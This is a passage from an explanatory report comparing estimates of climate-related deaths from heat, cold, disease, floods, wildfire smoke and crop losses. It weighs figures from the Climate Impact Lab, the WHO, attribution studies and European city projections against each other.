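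The middle 80% of the simulations range from 22 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 197 more. The median is 42 more, but a minority of very bad outcomes raises the average to 73. Carleton and colleagues account for uncertainty in the curves and in how strongly the climate responds to emissions, but not for the chance that their assumptions about adaptation are wrong.

Lower emissions would prevent most of the deaths that remain after adaptation. Under RCP4.5, with the same population and incomes, the average falls from 73 to 11 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 1.4 million deaths a year. In these simulations, the world warms by about 2.5°C by 2100 under RCP4.5 and by about 4.5°C under RCP8.5. The path closest to current policies reaches 2.9°C, much nearer to the lower figure. Because deaths in the model rise faster than temperature, the death rate on that path should also be much closer to 11 than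 to 73. A central estimate of 73 is therefore too high if current policies continue.

### What adaptation costs

People who survive the heat by spending money on air conditioning, or on rearranging work to avoid hot afternoons, have still lost something to warming. Carleton and colleagues could not observe all of this spending, so they inferred it from people's behaviour. If people in Seattle could protect themselves as well as people in Houston but choose not to, the protection must cost them more than they think it is worth. The value of the extra lives it would save is therefore a lower limit on its cost. The team estimated the whole cost of adjusting by adding up many small steps from a cooler climate to a hotter one.

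They express this cost in "death equivalents", the number of avoided deaths that people would value as much as the money spent. The global cost comes to 12 per 100,000, which raises the burden from 73 to 85. The 12 measures spending rather than deaths, so it does not belong in a death toll.

Adaptation costs matter most in rich regions. Europe avoids 96 deaths per 100,000 people but bears adaptation costs equivalent to 91, so in this accounting it gains very little from warming. In Pakistan the costs are equivalent to 54 deaths per 100,000, on top of 322 projected deaths. The method also assumes that people can buy any protection that is worth its price to them. That is reasonable for Seattle but less so for a village in Niger with no electricity, where a family may want a fan but have no way to run one.

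### The projection for 2050

In a March 2026 study from the Climate Impact Lab, Grover-Kopec and colleagues applied the same model to 2050, assuming SSP2 and a path to about 3°C of warming by 2100. They project about 391,000 additional deaths a year in low- and lower-middle-income countries and 39,000 in richer ones, although the two groups will have about the same number of people.

Places with similar heat can have very different increases in deaths because their incomes differ. Djibouti's death rate rises by 55 per 100,000 and Kuwait's by 25. Faisalabad in Pakistan has 9,400 additional deaths a year, compared with 600 in Phoenix. The ranking of countries changes little if the world warms by 2°C or 4°C instead of 3°C. In the model, the worst-affected countries have less than a 10% chance of avoiding a net increase in deaths, and a 10–25% chance of an increase at least twice the central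 figure.

Climate Impact Lab's press release for the projection, *Climate change is projected to cause ten times more people to die*, describes the 391,000 and 39,000 as people who will die "from the heat", but both figures are net temperature deaths, which subtract the fall in cold deaths from the rise in heat deaths. The model projects more heat deaths than these figures, particularly in rich countries, where the fall in cold deaths offsets much of the rise.

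The two numbers add up to 430,000 deaths a year, which is hard to reconcile with the global average increase of 1.4 deaths per 100,000 given in the same work. In a population of 9.5 billion, that average implies only about 130,000 deaths a year, whereas 430,000 would be 4.5 per 100,000, about three times the stated average. The gap doesn't appear to come from leaving out regions where deaths fall, because the two income groups contain 52% and 48% of the world's population and so cover everyone.

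The rate for poorer countries fits the larger total. An increase of about 8 per 100,000 among 52% of the world's people comes to roughly 395,000 deaths, close to the 391,000. This suggests that the average of 1.4 is the inconsistent figure, perhaps because it weights regions or simulations differently. Grover-Kopec and colleagues don't explain the gap. *Adaptation Roadmap Energy* (Grover-Kopec, Rode and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from July, again gives a global figure of 430,000. Anyone who uses the projection should give both figures, 130,000 and 430,000, until the Lab clears up the difference.

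The claim that there would be seven times more temperature deaths without economic growth depends on the same disputed average. It comes from dividing the death rate with frozen incomes, 10.7 per 100,000, by the rate with growth, 1.4. If the true rate with growth were 4.5 and growth still prevented about 9 deaths per 100,000, the rate without growth would be about three times as high. In either case, growth would prevent nearly 900,000 deaths a year.

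### A different answer for Europe

Masselot and colleagues projected heat and cold deaths to 2099 in 854 European cities, the same set that Barnes and colleagues studied in the summer of 2026. They used a separate curve for each city and each of five adult age groups. To isolate the effect of warming, they compared two futures with identical populations, one with a changing climate and one with the temperatures of 2000–2014.

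They also treated adaptation differently. Instead of estimating how much safer people will become, they assumed four levels of protection from heat and calculated the toll for each. The formula reduces the excess risk on every hot day by the same proportion:

adapted relative risk = 1 + (1 − reduction) × (present relative risk − 1)

With a 50% reduction, for example, a relative risk of 1.20 becomes 1.10. The risk from cold stays as it is.

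| Scenario | Protection from heat | Net added deaths, 2015–2099 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | No change | 617,000 | −791,000 to 2.4 million |
| SSP2-4.5 | No change | 636,000 | −957,000 to 2.4 million |
| SSP3-7.0 | No change | 2.3 million | 328,000 to 4.8 million |
| SSP3-7.0 | Risk halved | 268,000 | −1.1 million to 1.8 million |

Without adaptation, added heat deaths outnumber avoided cold deaths in the central estimate for every scenario. Masselot and colleagues call this clear evidence that net mortality will rise even in the mildest scenario. Their uncertainty intervals support that claim less clearly, because only the one for SSP3-7.0 without adaptation excludes a net fall in deaths. In SSP2-4.5, the older scenario nearest to current policies, halving the risk from heat would change the central estimate to a net fall in deaths in the second half of the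 century.

The European average combines opposite changes in the south and north. By the end of the century under SSP3-7.0, without adaptation, the yearly death rate from heat and cold rises by 124 per 100,000 in southern Europe and falls by 5 per 100,000 in northern Europe. The fall in the north is smaller in the 2090s than in the 2050s because, as warming continues, rising heat deaths offset more of the drop in cold deaths.

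These results conflict with the Climate Impact Lab's. For the end of the century, Carleton and colleagues project a net fall in Europe's death rate even without adaptation, whereas Masselot and colleagues project an increase of 45 per 100,000. For 2050, the Lab projects that temperature deaths will rise by 10 per 100,000 in Italy and Spain and fall by more than 70 in parts of Scandinavia. Without adaptation, Masselot and colleagues' city study projects increases of 55 in Italy and 46 in Spain, and falls of less than 10 in Scandinavia.

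Different assumptions about adaptation can explain part of the gap in the south, but not the disagreement over Europe that remains when neither model includes adaptation. The kind of data probably matters. Yearly records leave out people whom heat kills a few months early and include deaths that come many weeks after the cold, so they make cold look worse relative to heat than daily records do. The city study leaves out 60% of the population, including everyone in the countryside. But its curves come from local data for many of the cities, while the Lab predicts each region's curve from only two characteristics.

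It is therefore uncertain whether moderate warming would increase or decrease total deaths from heat and cold across Europe. The evidence for more deaths around the Mediterranean is much stronger, because both teams project an increase there.

Population ageing also raises projected heat deaths. Bakhtsiyarava, Kephart and colleagues (2025), in *Future temperature-related mortality in Latin American cities under climate change*, project that heat's share of deaths in 326 cities will rise from 0.87% to 2.06% by 2045–2054 under RCP8.5. In a milder scenario, they find that changes in the population's age alone would raise the rate of heat deaths by 176%. Old people are also more vulnerable to cold, so ageing offsets some of the benefit of milder winters. Attributing the whole increase in heat deaths from today to warming would therefore greatly overstate its effect. Masselot and colleagues avoid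 this error by comparing two futures with the same ageing population.

### Will rising incomes keep protecting people?

The Climate Impact Lab's projections depend heavily on the link between income and safety from heat. The team estimated this link by comparing richer and poorer places, which may differ in other ways. When Carleton and colleagues added the number of doctors, education and the quality of institutions to the model, the curves relating temperature to deaths barely changed, which makes income a more credible cause. But the effect of income on people over 64, who suffer most of the deaths, was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The team also ruled out curves in which higher income makes people more vulnerable, so the model can predict change in only one direction.

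The records come mostly from places with middle or high incomes, so the effect of economic growth in the poorest countries is an extrapolation. The team had left India out of the estimation because its records don't separate age groups, so they could use it to test the model. The model predicted less harm from warming there than the Indian data implied.

Masselot and colleagues cite studies in which the risk from heat fell by 30–60% in Spain over a few decades, and by more in Sweden and Switzerland. It fell little or not at all in the UK, Greece and Czechia, even though Czechia became much richer. Economic growth makes protection from heat affordable, but it doesn't ensure that people and governments buy it.

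The estimates could also be too high. The model assumes that a given income will buy about as much protection in 2100 as it does now. If air conditioners and solar panels keep getting cheaper, a family in 2060 could protect itself on an income that would be too low today. Carleton and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overstate deaths for this reason. They also leave out migration, which would reduce deaths if people could move from hot regions to cool ones.

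### Access to electricity

Air conditioning is one of the best-proven protections against heat, but it needs reliable power. In their follow-up study on energy, Grover-Kopec and colleagues found that only the richest fifth of the world's people now use noticeably more electricity on hot days. They project that warming will raise yearly electricity use in low-income countries by 0.03 gigajoules per person by 2050, enough to run one LED bulb for four months. In middle-income countries, the projected increase is seven times as large.

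They identify 18 countries where large increases in temperature deaths coincide with very small increases in electricity use, and call this the "Mortality-Cooling Trap". Thirteen are in northern sub-Saharan Africa, and most of the others are in southern Asia. Together they account for 377,000 of the 430,000 added deaths a year, or about 88%. Pakistan accounts for 150,000, according to Dawn's *Lack of access to cooling to amplify heat deaths in Pakistan*. The global total therefore depends heavily on whether people in a few poor countries, especially Pakistan, can keep cool.

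The overlap between high deaths and low electricity use is less striking because the Lab predicts both from income and climate, so hot, poor places come out badly on both. The death projections don't include electricity supply as a separate factor, so they could miss the effect of daily power cuts in a country that gets richer, or of a good grid in one that stays poor.

Poor electricity supply may limit the use of cooling. In eight of the 18 countries, fewer than 20% of rural people have enough electricity for a few lights, a fan and a television. Refindustry, a trade site, reports an estimate that almost 1.1 billion poor people across 77 hot countries are at high risk of lacking adequate cooling. Even people with air conditioners can't always use them. KLKN-TV's *Keeping cool saves thousands of lives yearly* reports that eight countries, including Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, limited air conditioning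 in offices during the energy shortage that followed the war in Iran.

Some protections against heat use little electricity. Grover-Kopec and colleagues cite studies in which heat warnings, combined with home visits and hospital preparations, cut deaths on hot days by more than half. Most of the evidence comes from rich countries, though, and warnings help less where people have no cool place to go.

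### Humid heat and deaths among the young

Sweat cools the body only if it evaporates, and in humid air it evaporates slowly. A day at 35°C can therefore be much more dangerous on the coast of Bangladesh than in a desert. Carleton and colleagues left humidity out because they lacked detailed historical data and because projections of it are very uncertain. Masselot and colleagues also left it out, but they cite studies in which average temperature alone accounts for most of the effect on deaths. Those studies provide less evidence about the hottest and most humid places, where records are scarce.

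Mexico has both good death records and extreme humid heat. In *Heat disproportionately kills young people* (2024), Wilson, Bressler and colleagues measured heat there by wet-bulb temperature, which combines temperature and humidity. They found that people under 35 accounted for 75% of heat deaths, while people 50 and over accounted for 96% of cold deaths. By the end of the century, under SSP3-7.0, they project 32% more temperature-related deaths among people under 35 and 33% fewer among people 35 and over.

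This is almost the reverse of the pattern in Europe and in the 40-country sample, where heat mostly kills the old. One possible reason is that young people in Mexico are more likely to work outdoors. The geographer Cascade Tuholske, who co-wrote the study, similarly told the Bloomberg reporter Roston that Pakistan's dependence on outdoor labour is part of what makes its heat so dangerous.

If the Mexican pattern holds in other hot countries, net death counts are a poor measure of the harm, because a young person who dies of heat loses far more years of life than an old person gains from a milder winter. One country can't show how common the pattern is, but the places that face the largest increases have climates more like Mexico's than Germany's.

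### Heat beyond anything on record

By 2100, many places will have days hotter than any in their records, so researchers have to extend their curves of death risk against temperature beyond the data. Carleton and colleagues tested the effect of assuming either that the risk stops rising above the highest observed temperature or that it keeps rising in a straight line. The global result hardly changed, partly because days that hot remain a small share of the year and partly because in their model people are much better protected by then.

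Both tests assume that nothing fundamentally new happens at higher temperatures. But at some combinations of heat and humidity, even a healthy person resting in the shade can't lose heat fast enough to survive for long. If large populations faced such conditions during a power cut, deaths could rise much more steeply than either test allows. Existing death records can't be used to estimate how likely this is. The possibility casts more doubt on the upper end of the projections for very high warming than on the central estimate for 2050.

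### Bill Gates and the effect of growth

In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, Bill Gates used the Climate Impact Lab's work to argue for a change of priorities in his memo *Three Tough Truths About Climate*. He wrote that expected economic growth in poor countries would cut projected deaths from climate change by more than half. He inferred that faster growth would save even more people, and that governments and donors should judge climate spending alongside spending on health and farming, by how much each improves lives.

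Gates's number matches the model, in which income growth cuts the global toll in 2100 from 221 to 104 deaths per 100,000, a fall of 53%. But the projected 73 deaths per 100,000 already account for this growth and for people's adjustment to the climate. His further inference, that faster growth would lower deaths more, also follows from the model, because temperature affects death rates less in richer regions.

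Growth helps the countries Gates had most in mind less than the average suggests. It cuts the toll by 74% in India, but by only 33% in sub-Saharan Africa, 27% in Pakistan and 23% in Bangladesh. Under SSP3, these places don't become rich enough for most people to afford good protection. This supports Gates's case for helping them grow faster, but it also means they can't rely on growth to protect them.

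Critics objected mainly that the memo seemed to present a choice between fighting poverty and shifting to clean energy. The climate scientist Michael Mann said that Gates had it backwards, because climate change is itself the greatest threat to developing countries. The economist Jeffrey Sachs saw no reason to choose, since the world can afford both.

The model's results partly support both sides. With the same incomes, moving from RCP8.5 to RCP4.5 prevents 85% of the remaining deaths in 2100, so emission cuts on that scale matter even in a richer world. But much of that reduction in emissions is already likely under current policies, and the further cuts now under debate would prevent fewer temperature deaths. They would also prevent few deaths before 2050, because the emission paths will have barely separated by then, whereas electricity and higher incomes could save lives within years.

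The model mostly leaves Mann's objection unanswered, because it takes future incomes from scenarios in which warming does no economic damage. When Carleton and colleagues let warming slow growth, their estimate of the cost of each tonne of carbon dioxide changed only slightly. But they relied on one earlier estimate of the economic damage, so their test can't rule out a much larger effect in countries such as Niger and Pakistan.

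## Disease, floods, storms and smoke

Heat and cold act directly on the body, so researchers can estimate their toll from records of temperature and deaths. Warming does most of its other harm less directly. It helps the germs that cause diarrhoea multiply in food and water, lets mosquitoes carry malaria into cool highlands, and dries out forests that then burn. Researchers usually estimate the deaths from each cause separately and add them up. The WHO used this method in 2014 to reach its well-known total of about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050.

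### How the WHO reached 250,000

The WHO's *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change on selected causes* (2014) compares two futures with the same population and economic growth. The first has the climate projected under A1b, an older medium-high emissions scenario, and the second has the average climate of 1961–1990.

For each cause, the researchers first forecast how many people would die of it without climate change. They extended past trends that link death rates to income, education and better technology. They then estimated how much a warmer climate would add. For diarrhoea they multiplied the forecast by the attributable fraction, as in studies of heat, with a relative risk (RR) that grows with warming:

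RR = exp(β × warming)

The value of β sets how quickly the risk rises. If it is 0.05, each degree raises the risk by about 5%.

The team used different models for other causes. For heat, it applied a single curve from Japan to people over 65 everywhere and assumed they would adapt halfway to the new climate. For malaria, it estimated how many people would live where the disease can spread. For undernutrition, it linked models of crops, food trade and child growth.

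| Cause | Deaths in 2030 (range) | Deaths in 2050 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Undernutrition, under 5 | 95,000 (−120,000 to 310,000) | 85,000 (−29,000 to 164,000) |
| Malaria | 60,000 (38,000 to 117,000) | 33,000 (23,000 to 41,000) |
| Diarrhoea, under 15 | 48,000 (21,000 to 68,000) | 33,000 (15,000 to 49,000) |
| Heat, over 65 | 38,000 (27,000 to 48,000) | 95,000 (71,000 to 127,000) |
| Dengue | 258 (136 to 331) | 282 (195 to 342) |
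| Total | 241,000 | 245,000 |

The WHO calculated deaths only for 2030 and 2050, and the familiar figure of 250,000 a year is a rounded value for the whole period between them. That figure is very uncertain. For undernutrition, the largest cause of the projected deaths in 2030, the range runs from 120,000 fewer deaths to 310,000 more. This range covers only one standard deviation on either side of the average, so the true figure could well lie outside it.

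### Why some causes shrink as the world warms

The WHO projects that climate change will cause fewer deaths from undernutrition, malaria and diarrhoea in 2050 than in 2030, even though the climate will be hotter. For undernutrition and diarrhoea, which it counts as childhood causes, this is because it expects far fewer children to die whatever the climate.

Suppose that without warming, diarrhoea would kill a million children in 2030 but only 500,000 in 2050, as more families get clean water and medical care. If β is 0.05, 1.5°C of warming causes 7.2% of the deaths in 2030, or about 72,000. By 2050, 2°C of warming raises the share to 9.5%, but the number of deaths due to warming falls to about 48,000.

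Heat deaths rise because there will be more old people as well as hotter days. So although the total stays nearly constant, deaths shift from the young to the old. Between 2030 and 2050, the share of added deaths from undernutrition and diarrhoea in children falls from 59% to 48%, while the share from heat rises from 16% to 39%. The total years of life lost would probably fall.

This depends on continued progress in poor countries. The WHO itself calls it optimistic to assume that development will continue without major disruption until the middle of the century, and it projects more deaths if economic growth is slow.

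The fall in malaria deaths is harder to interpret. In 2030, central Africa has about 56,700 of the 60,000 projected deaths. In 2050 it has none, while eastern Africa's toll rises from 143 to about 22,200. These swings probably come from the model's design. The model uses temperature, rainfall and income to draw a boundary around the areas where malaria can spread, then scales each country's present malaria deaths by the change in the number of people inside the boundary. A small shift of the boundary across a crowded region can add thousands of deaths, and where the boundary doesn't move, warming adds none. The world total for malaria therefore depends on where the model draws the boundary in a few countries.

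### What the WHO figure leaves out

The WHO says its total does not predict the overall effect of climate change on health. The total excludes river floods, water scarcity, major heatwaves, economic damage, migration, war and any abrupt change in climate or society. The team modelled coastal floods but found the results too uncertain to include.

Andrew Haines, a former director of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and Kristie Ebi reviewed the evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Haines 2019). They called the WHO figure a "conservative estimate", according to Live Science's *More Than 250,000 People May Die Each Year Due to Climate Change*. They pointed to people who lose their homes, farmers who get less done in the heat, and patients who go untreated when extreme weather disrupts health services.

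The WHO also left out the fall in deaths from cold, which would have lowered rather than raised its estimate. It reasoned that the harm from more extreme heat would greatly outweigh this fall. The later projections for Europe show that this is less certain than it seemed in 2014.

Of the WHO's projections, the one for heat now looks the most outdated. The WHO projected 38,000 heat deaths from warming in 2030, whereas the Lancet Countdown attributes about 508,000 to warming in 2023. The two figures should differ, because the newer one covers all ages and all human-caused warming and does not assume that people adapt. Even so, the newer figure for heat alone is twice the WHO's 2030 total for all the causes it covered.

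The WHO still uses the figure. WHO Africa's *Climate Change* page gives 250,000 deaths a year without the warning that the estimate is partial. The WHO's *Six climate and health actions could save 1.6 million lives* (2026), published in November, gives a newer number, but it estimates how many lives six measures could save each year. It does not replace the projection of deaths from warming.

### Four million deaths since 2000

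The WHO's 2014 figure covers future deaths. The most quoted total for the recent past comes from Colin Carlson, a biologist who studies global change and disease. In *After millions of preventable deaths* (2024), he calculated that climate change would have killed about four million people between 2000 and the end of 2024.

Carlson used a formula from the early 2000s, when a team led by the epidemiologist Anthony McMichael estimated how many people had died of malnutrition, diarrhoea, malaria, heat and floods in 2000, and what share of those deaths was due to climate change. The team attributed 166,000 deaths to climate change. Twenty-five years at that rate comes to 4.15 million, so Carlson's total is roughly what one gets by assuming the same number of deaths every year since 2000.

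The world has warmed, which would raise the toll, but far fewer children now die of diarrhoea and malaria, which would lower it. A constant rate is reasonable only if these changes roughly cancel out.

Grist's *Climate change has killed 4 million people since 2000* calls the total an underestimate, "probably a big one", because the formula leaves out dengue, wildfire smoke, suicides and many other causes. Diarmid Campbell-Lendrum, who worked with McMichael and now leads climate and health at the WHO, said the team had known from the start that its figure was conservative.

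Newer estimates of heat deaths support that view. The Lancet Countdown estimated 508,000 heat deaths for 2023, more than forty times the 12,000 that McMichael's team estimated for 2000. But the formula's malaria figure now looks too high, partly because of Carlson's own later work.

### What attribution studies have found

Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change*, looked for studies of the present or recent past that used both a statistical link between climate and health and a counterfactual climate without human influence. They found only 20, and all but one of the 20 reported substantial harm. The earliest to attribute heat deaths to human-caused climate change in this way dates from 2016.

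Five of the studies can each be used to estimate yearly deaths from a single cause across many countries. The table lists these estimates alongside the WHO's older figures.

| Cause | Attribution studies, recent years | WHO, for 2000 | WHO, for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undernutrition | No study | 77,000 | 95,000 |
| Diarrhoea | No study | 47,000 | 48,000 |
| Malaria | 2,366 | 27,000 | 60,000 |
| Heat | 9,702 (43 countries) | 12,000 | 38,000 |
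| Dengue | 3,925 | Not included | 258 |
| Extreme weather other than heat | 2,560 | 2,000 (floods only) | Not included |
| Smoke from fires | 12,566 | Not included | Not included |
| Total | 31,119 | 166,000 | 241,000 |

The total of 31,119 is less than a fifth of the WHO's figure for 2000, but the gap doesn't show that the WHO overestimated fivefold. Nobody has done an attribution study of deaths from undernutrition or diarrhoea, which made up three-quarters of the WHO's figure. Climate change may cause as many of these deaths as the WHO estimated, or far fewer.

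The studies also miss many of the places where warming probably does the most harm. Of the seven that looked at a city or region within a country, six were in rich countries. Four of the six studies of individual extreme weather events were in Europe. Seventeen of the 20 studies concerned risks from temperature. Carlson and colleagues list dozens of infectious diseases that nobody has studied in this way, along with mental illness and chronic conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease.

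Where the studies overlap with the WHO's estimates, some of their tolls are higher and others lower. For dengue, the attributed toll is about 15 times what the WHO projected for 2030. Carlson and colleagues calculated it by applying an estimate that warming causes 18% of dengue cases to about 21,800 dengue deaths a year. For malaria, the attributed toll is less than a tenth of the WHO's figure for 2000.

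### Malaria in Africa

The low malaria figure comes from a study of infections in children in sub-Saharan Africa. It estimated that in 2010–2014 climate change had raised the share of children with malaria by 0.09 percentage points, when about 24% of children were infected. Carlson and colleagues assumed that deaths rise in proportion to infections:

0.09 / 24 × 631,000 malaria deaths a year = 2,366

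The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4,900 fewer deaths to 19,400 more, so the study can't rule out that warming has slightly reduced malaria. This is biologically possible because mosquitoes and the malaria parasite do best at moderate temperatures. Warming can spread the disease in the highlands of Ethiopia while making hot lowlands less suitable for it. Across the continent, the two effects partly cancel out.

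But warming can also raise malaria deaths without changing where mosquitoes live. A flood may destroy a family's house and bed nets, wash out the road and close the nearest clinic. A child who would have recovered with a few days of cheap drugs may then die. In Africa, such damage may matter more than any change in the mosquitoes' range, because so many people already live where malaria spreads.

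Neither estimate captures this well. The WHO's model uses only average climate and income, and assumes that the death rate among people at risk stays the same. The attribution study measured infections, so it would miss a rise in deaths among infected children who can't get treatment. The small attributed toll is good evidence that warmer air alone had not greatly increased malaria in Africa by 2014, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of more severe floods and storms.

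### Deaths from storms and floods

People who think the danger of climate change is overstated often point out that recorded disaster deaths have fallen greatly over the past century, even though the population has grown several times over. Forecasts now give people time to leave, and more people have sturdy houses or a shelter nearby.

This fall in deaths shows how much protection matters but, as with cold deaths, a trend alone can't isolate the effect of warming. Deaths might have fallen further in a cooler climate.

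Poverty still greatly increases the risk of death. In the past decade, the death rate from extreme weather was 15 times higher in vulnerable regions than in less vulnerable ones, according to the WHO. Economic growth may not reduce that risk immediately. In the WHO's 2014 model of coastal floods, the risk of death rises as a poor country starts to develop, because cities spread along the coast faster than defences improve. It peaks at about 0.67 on a development index that runs from 0 to 1, then declines.

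Recorded deaths are also only part of the toll. Officials mostly count people who drown or die under falling buildings, and they stop counting soon after the storm. But people can lose their jobs and savings because of a storm, or the hospital that treated them regularly can close. If a man with heart disease stops buying his medicine as a result and dies two years later, the storm will not be listed on his death certificate.

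Researchers can look for deaths that official counts miss by comparing death rates in places hit by storms with the rates expected there without the storms. In a 2024 study of the United States, Young and Hsiang found many such deaths in the years after storms. This is consistent with the fall in recorded deaths, because warnings and shelters save people from drowning but do little for those who lose a job or access to a doctor.

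Deaths years after a storm are harder to attribute than deaths during a hot week, because many other things can change in a town over several years. These delayed deaths also don't show that storms have become deadlier, since earlier storms probably caused uncounted deaths too. Warming is responsible for only some of these deaths, because a cooler climate would also have had storms.

The current estimate is that climate change causes about 2,560 deaths a year through storms, floods and other extreme weather, excluding heatwaves. It comes from a study of 185 events between 2000 and 2019. The true number could be many times larger if delayed deaths are also common outside the United States.

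### Wildfire smoke

Wildfire smoke kills far more people than flames do, because fine particles travel long distances and enter the lungs and blood. The Lancet Countdown's *2025 report* estimates that this smoke killed 154,000 people in 2024, the most on record. That was 36% above the average for 2003–2012, according to Gavi's *Fire-breathing dragon clouds*.

Most of these people would probably have died of smoke in a cooler climate too, because forests have always burned. Average smoke concentrations worldwide have not clearly risen. More people now breathe harmful smoke mainly because the population has grown, particularly in fire-prone regions, according to the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Particulate matter from wildfires causes globally over 100,000 annual deaths*. But fires have worsened in some areas, such as western Canada and the western United States.

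In the table of attribution studies, climate change accounts for 12,566 smoke deaths a year in 2010–2019, with a range of about 3,500 to 30,000. Researchers attributed about 10% of U.S. wildfire smoke deaths in 2006–2020 to climate change, according to The Daily Climate's *Climate change-linked wildfire smoke blamed for thousands of U.S. deaths*. If the same share held worldwide in 2024, warming would have caused about 15,000 of that year's 154,000 smoke deaths. The share has probably risen since 2006–2020, so this is a rough minimum.

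The total for all smoke may be too low. Most models treat smoke particles as no more harmful than particles from traffic or factories. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, cites a study which found that this assumption can underestimate deaths from wildfire smoke by up to 93%.

Projections for the United States suggest the same problem. *Death toll of wildfire smoke could become very costly for the United States* (ten Brinke, 2025) reports an estimate of 70,000 American deaths a year by 2050 if warming continues at its present rate. That is an increase of 73%, which implies about 40,000 deaths a year already. Compared with the global estimate, this would give the United States more than a quarter of the world's smoke deaths. That is unlikely for a country with about 4% of the world's people, so either the global estimate is too low or the American one is too high.

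The American estimate also suggests that even cutting emissions enough to slow warming drastically would lower the toll only slightly by 2050. Air filters and better fire management could save lives sooner.

### The World Economic Forum's 14.5 million

The World Economic Forum's *Climate Crisis May Cause 14.5 Million Deaths by 2050* (2024) gives a larger total for the same decades. It covers floods, droughts, heatwaves, tropical storms, wildfires and rising seas. The total averages a little over half a million deaths a year from 2024, about twice the WHO's figure.

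The two totals mostly count different deaths. Floods account for 8.5 million of the Forum's deaths and droughts for 3.2 million, together 81% of its total, whereas the WHO left out river floods and repeated severe droughts. Adding the totals could still count some deaths twice, because some people whom the Forum counts as drought victims would die of undernutrition, which the WHO includes.

The Forum also expects air pollution to cause almost nine million deaths a year. At that rate, pollution deaths would pass the headline total of 14.5 million in less than two years, so that total can't include them.

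The flood figure is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. At more than 300,000 deaths a year, it is over a hundred times the attribution studies' figure for all extreme weather except heatwaves. Worse floods, and uncounted deaths in the years after them, could explain part of the gap. Without the 8.5 million flood deaths, the Forum's total falls to six million, or about 220,000 a year, slightly less than the WHO's estimate.

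## Gradual crop losses and deaths from undernutrition

Undernutrition is the largest cause of death in the WHO's projection for 2030, but no attribution study has measured how many of these deaths are due to warming. Death records help little because undernourished children usually die of pneumonia or diarrhoea.

Researchers estimate deaths from undernutrition by linking several models. The first estimates crop yields from temperature and rainfall, the next estimates prices and trade from those yields, and the last ones estimate diets from the food supply and deaths from diets. An error in the estimated yields therefore carries through to the estimated deaths. The models track slow changes in the average harvest, so they leave out single disastrous years.

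### From temperature to yields

Heat makes crops ripen sooner, which leaves less time for the grain to fill. Drought and very hot days do further damage. Researchers estimate the combined effect in two ways.

Process-based models use plant biology to simulate how a crop grows. Jägermeyr, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Climate impacts on global agriculture emerge earlier*, ran 12 of these models with projections from five climate models. Statistical models are based on data from real harvests. Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, collected yields of six staple crops from 12,658 regions in 54 countries and measured how those yields varied with the weather.

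A process-based model can simulate conditions that no farmer has yet faced, but the modeller has to assume how farmers will respond. Statistical models include farmers' actual responses but are less reliable outside the range of past conditions.

The table compares their results for the end of the century. It also includes the median change per degree from *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change*, which pools published simulations without adaptation.

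| Crop | Pooled simulations, per 1°C | Jägermeyr and colleagues, low emissions | Jägermeyr and colleagues, high emissions | Hultgren and colleagues, high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | −7.1% | −6% | −24% | About −40% in the US, eastern China and southern Africa |
| Wheat | −3.7% | +9% | +18% | −15% to −40% in most main regions |
| Soybean | −4.0% | +2% | −2% | −50% in the US, +20% in wet parts of Brazil |
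| Rice | −2.3% | +3% | +2% | Small global gain |

The high-emissions columns use SSP5-8.5 or RCP8.5, so they overstate the changes expected under current policies. The Hultgren team projects that warming will lower global yields by 8% by 2050, whatever happens to emissions, according to Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* (2025).

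Both methods project large maize losses, but their wheat projections conflict. The process-based models project gains in Canada and the northern United States, where cold now limits the crop, while Hultgren and colleagues project wheat losses of 30–40% in both countries.

The process-based results have also changed a lot. In the previous round, published in 2014, the average projection under high emissions was a gain of 1% for maize, 15% for soybean and 23% for rice. In the 2021 round, the projections for all three were 17 to 25 percentage points lower, while wheat's was 8 points higher. Jägermeyr and colleagues attribute the changes to warmer climate projections and improved crop models. Given changes this large, another round could move the results again.

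### The dispute over CO2 fertilisation

The estimates for wheat depend most on how much the crop gains from extra carbon dioxide. Plants make sugar from the gas, and most grow faster and lose less water when the air contains more of it, an effect called CO2 fertilisation. Maize benefits less than wheat, rice or soybean because its leaves already concentrate the gas.

Jägermeyr and colleagues ran their crop models with and without the rise in carbon dioxide. With CO2 held at its 2015 level, high-emissions warming cut wheat production by 15% and maize production by 30% in the median model. When CO2 was allowed to rise, its fertilising effect turned the wheat loss into a 10% gain and reduced the maize loss to 22%.

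The effect of heat alone on yields is less disputed. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture* pooled 1,010 published estimates and found that higher temperatures reduce yields of all four main crops almost everywhere if CO2 fertilisation and adaptation are left out.

The fertilisation effect will be smaller in the next few decades, because carbon dioxide will be far below the 1,122 parts per million that SSP5-8.5 reaches in 2099. In the median model, 500 parts per million, roughly the level in 2050 on a medium path, raises wheat yields by 8% and maize yields by 2%. As cropland warming increases from 1°C to 2°C, wheat yields fall by about 5% and maize yields by about 7.5%. By these figures, wheat yields could stay roughly level until mid-century, while maize yields would already be falling.

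Statistical models have trouble isolating carbon dioxide's effect on past harvests, because its concentration has risen at nearly the same rate everywhere while seeds and fertilisers also improved. Field experiments broadly support the range of effects in the process-based models, but there are few data for very high concentrations.

Wheat and rice grown with more carbon dioxide tend to contain less protein, iron and zinc, so a harvest that is 10% larger doesn't provide 10% more of these nutrients. People who live mainly on these grains would be affected most. The two main estimates of deaths don't include this loss of nutrients.

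### How much adaptation offsets

In the pooled simulations, adaptation reduces the median yield loss from 6.2% to 1.6%. But modellers can assume that every farmer plants a better variety or sows earlier, while real farmers may not hear of the new seed or may be unable to afford it.

Hultgren and colleagues estimated how much farmers adapt by comparing how badly the same weather damages crops in places with different climates, incomes and irrigation. Carleton and colleagues used a similar approach for heat deaths. Under high emissions, Hultgren and colleagues project that adaptation and rising incomes will offset 23% of losses in 2050 and 34% by the end of the century. Under moderate emissions, which are closer to current policies, they project offsets of only 6% and 12%.

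These averages hide large differences between crops. By 2100, adaptation offsets 79% of the harm to rice but has no clear effect on wheat.

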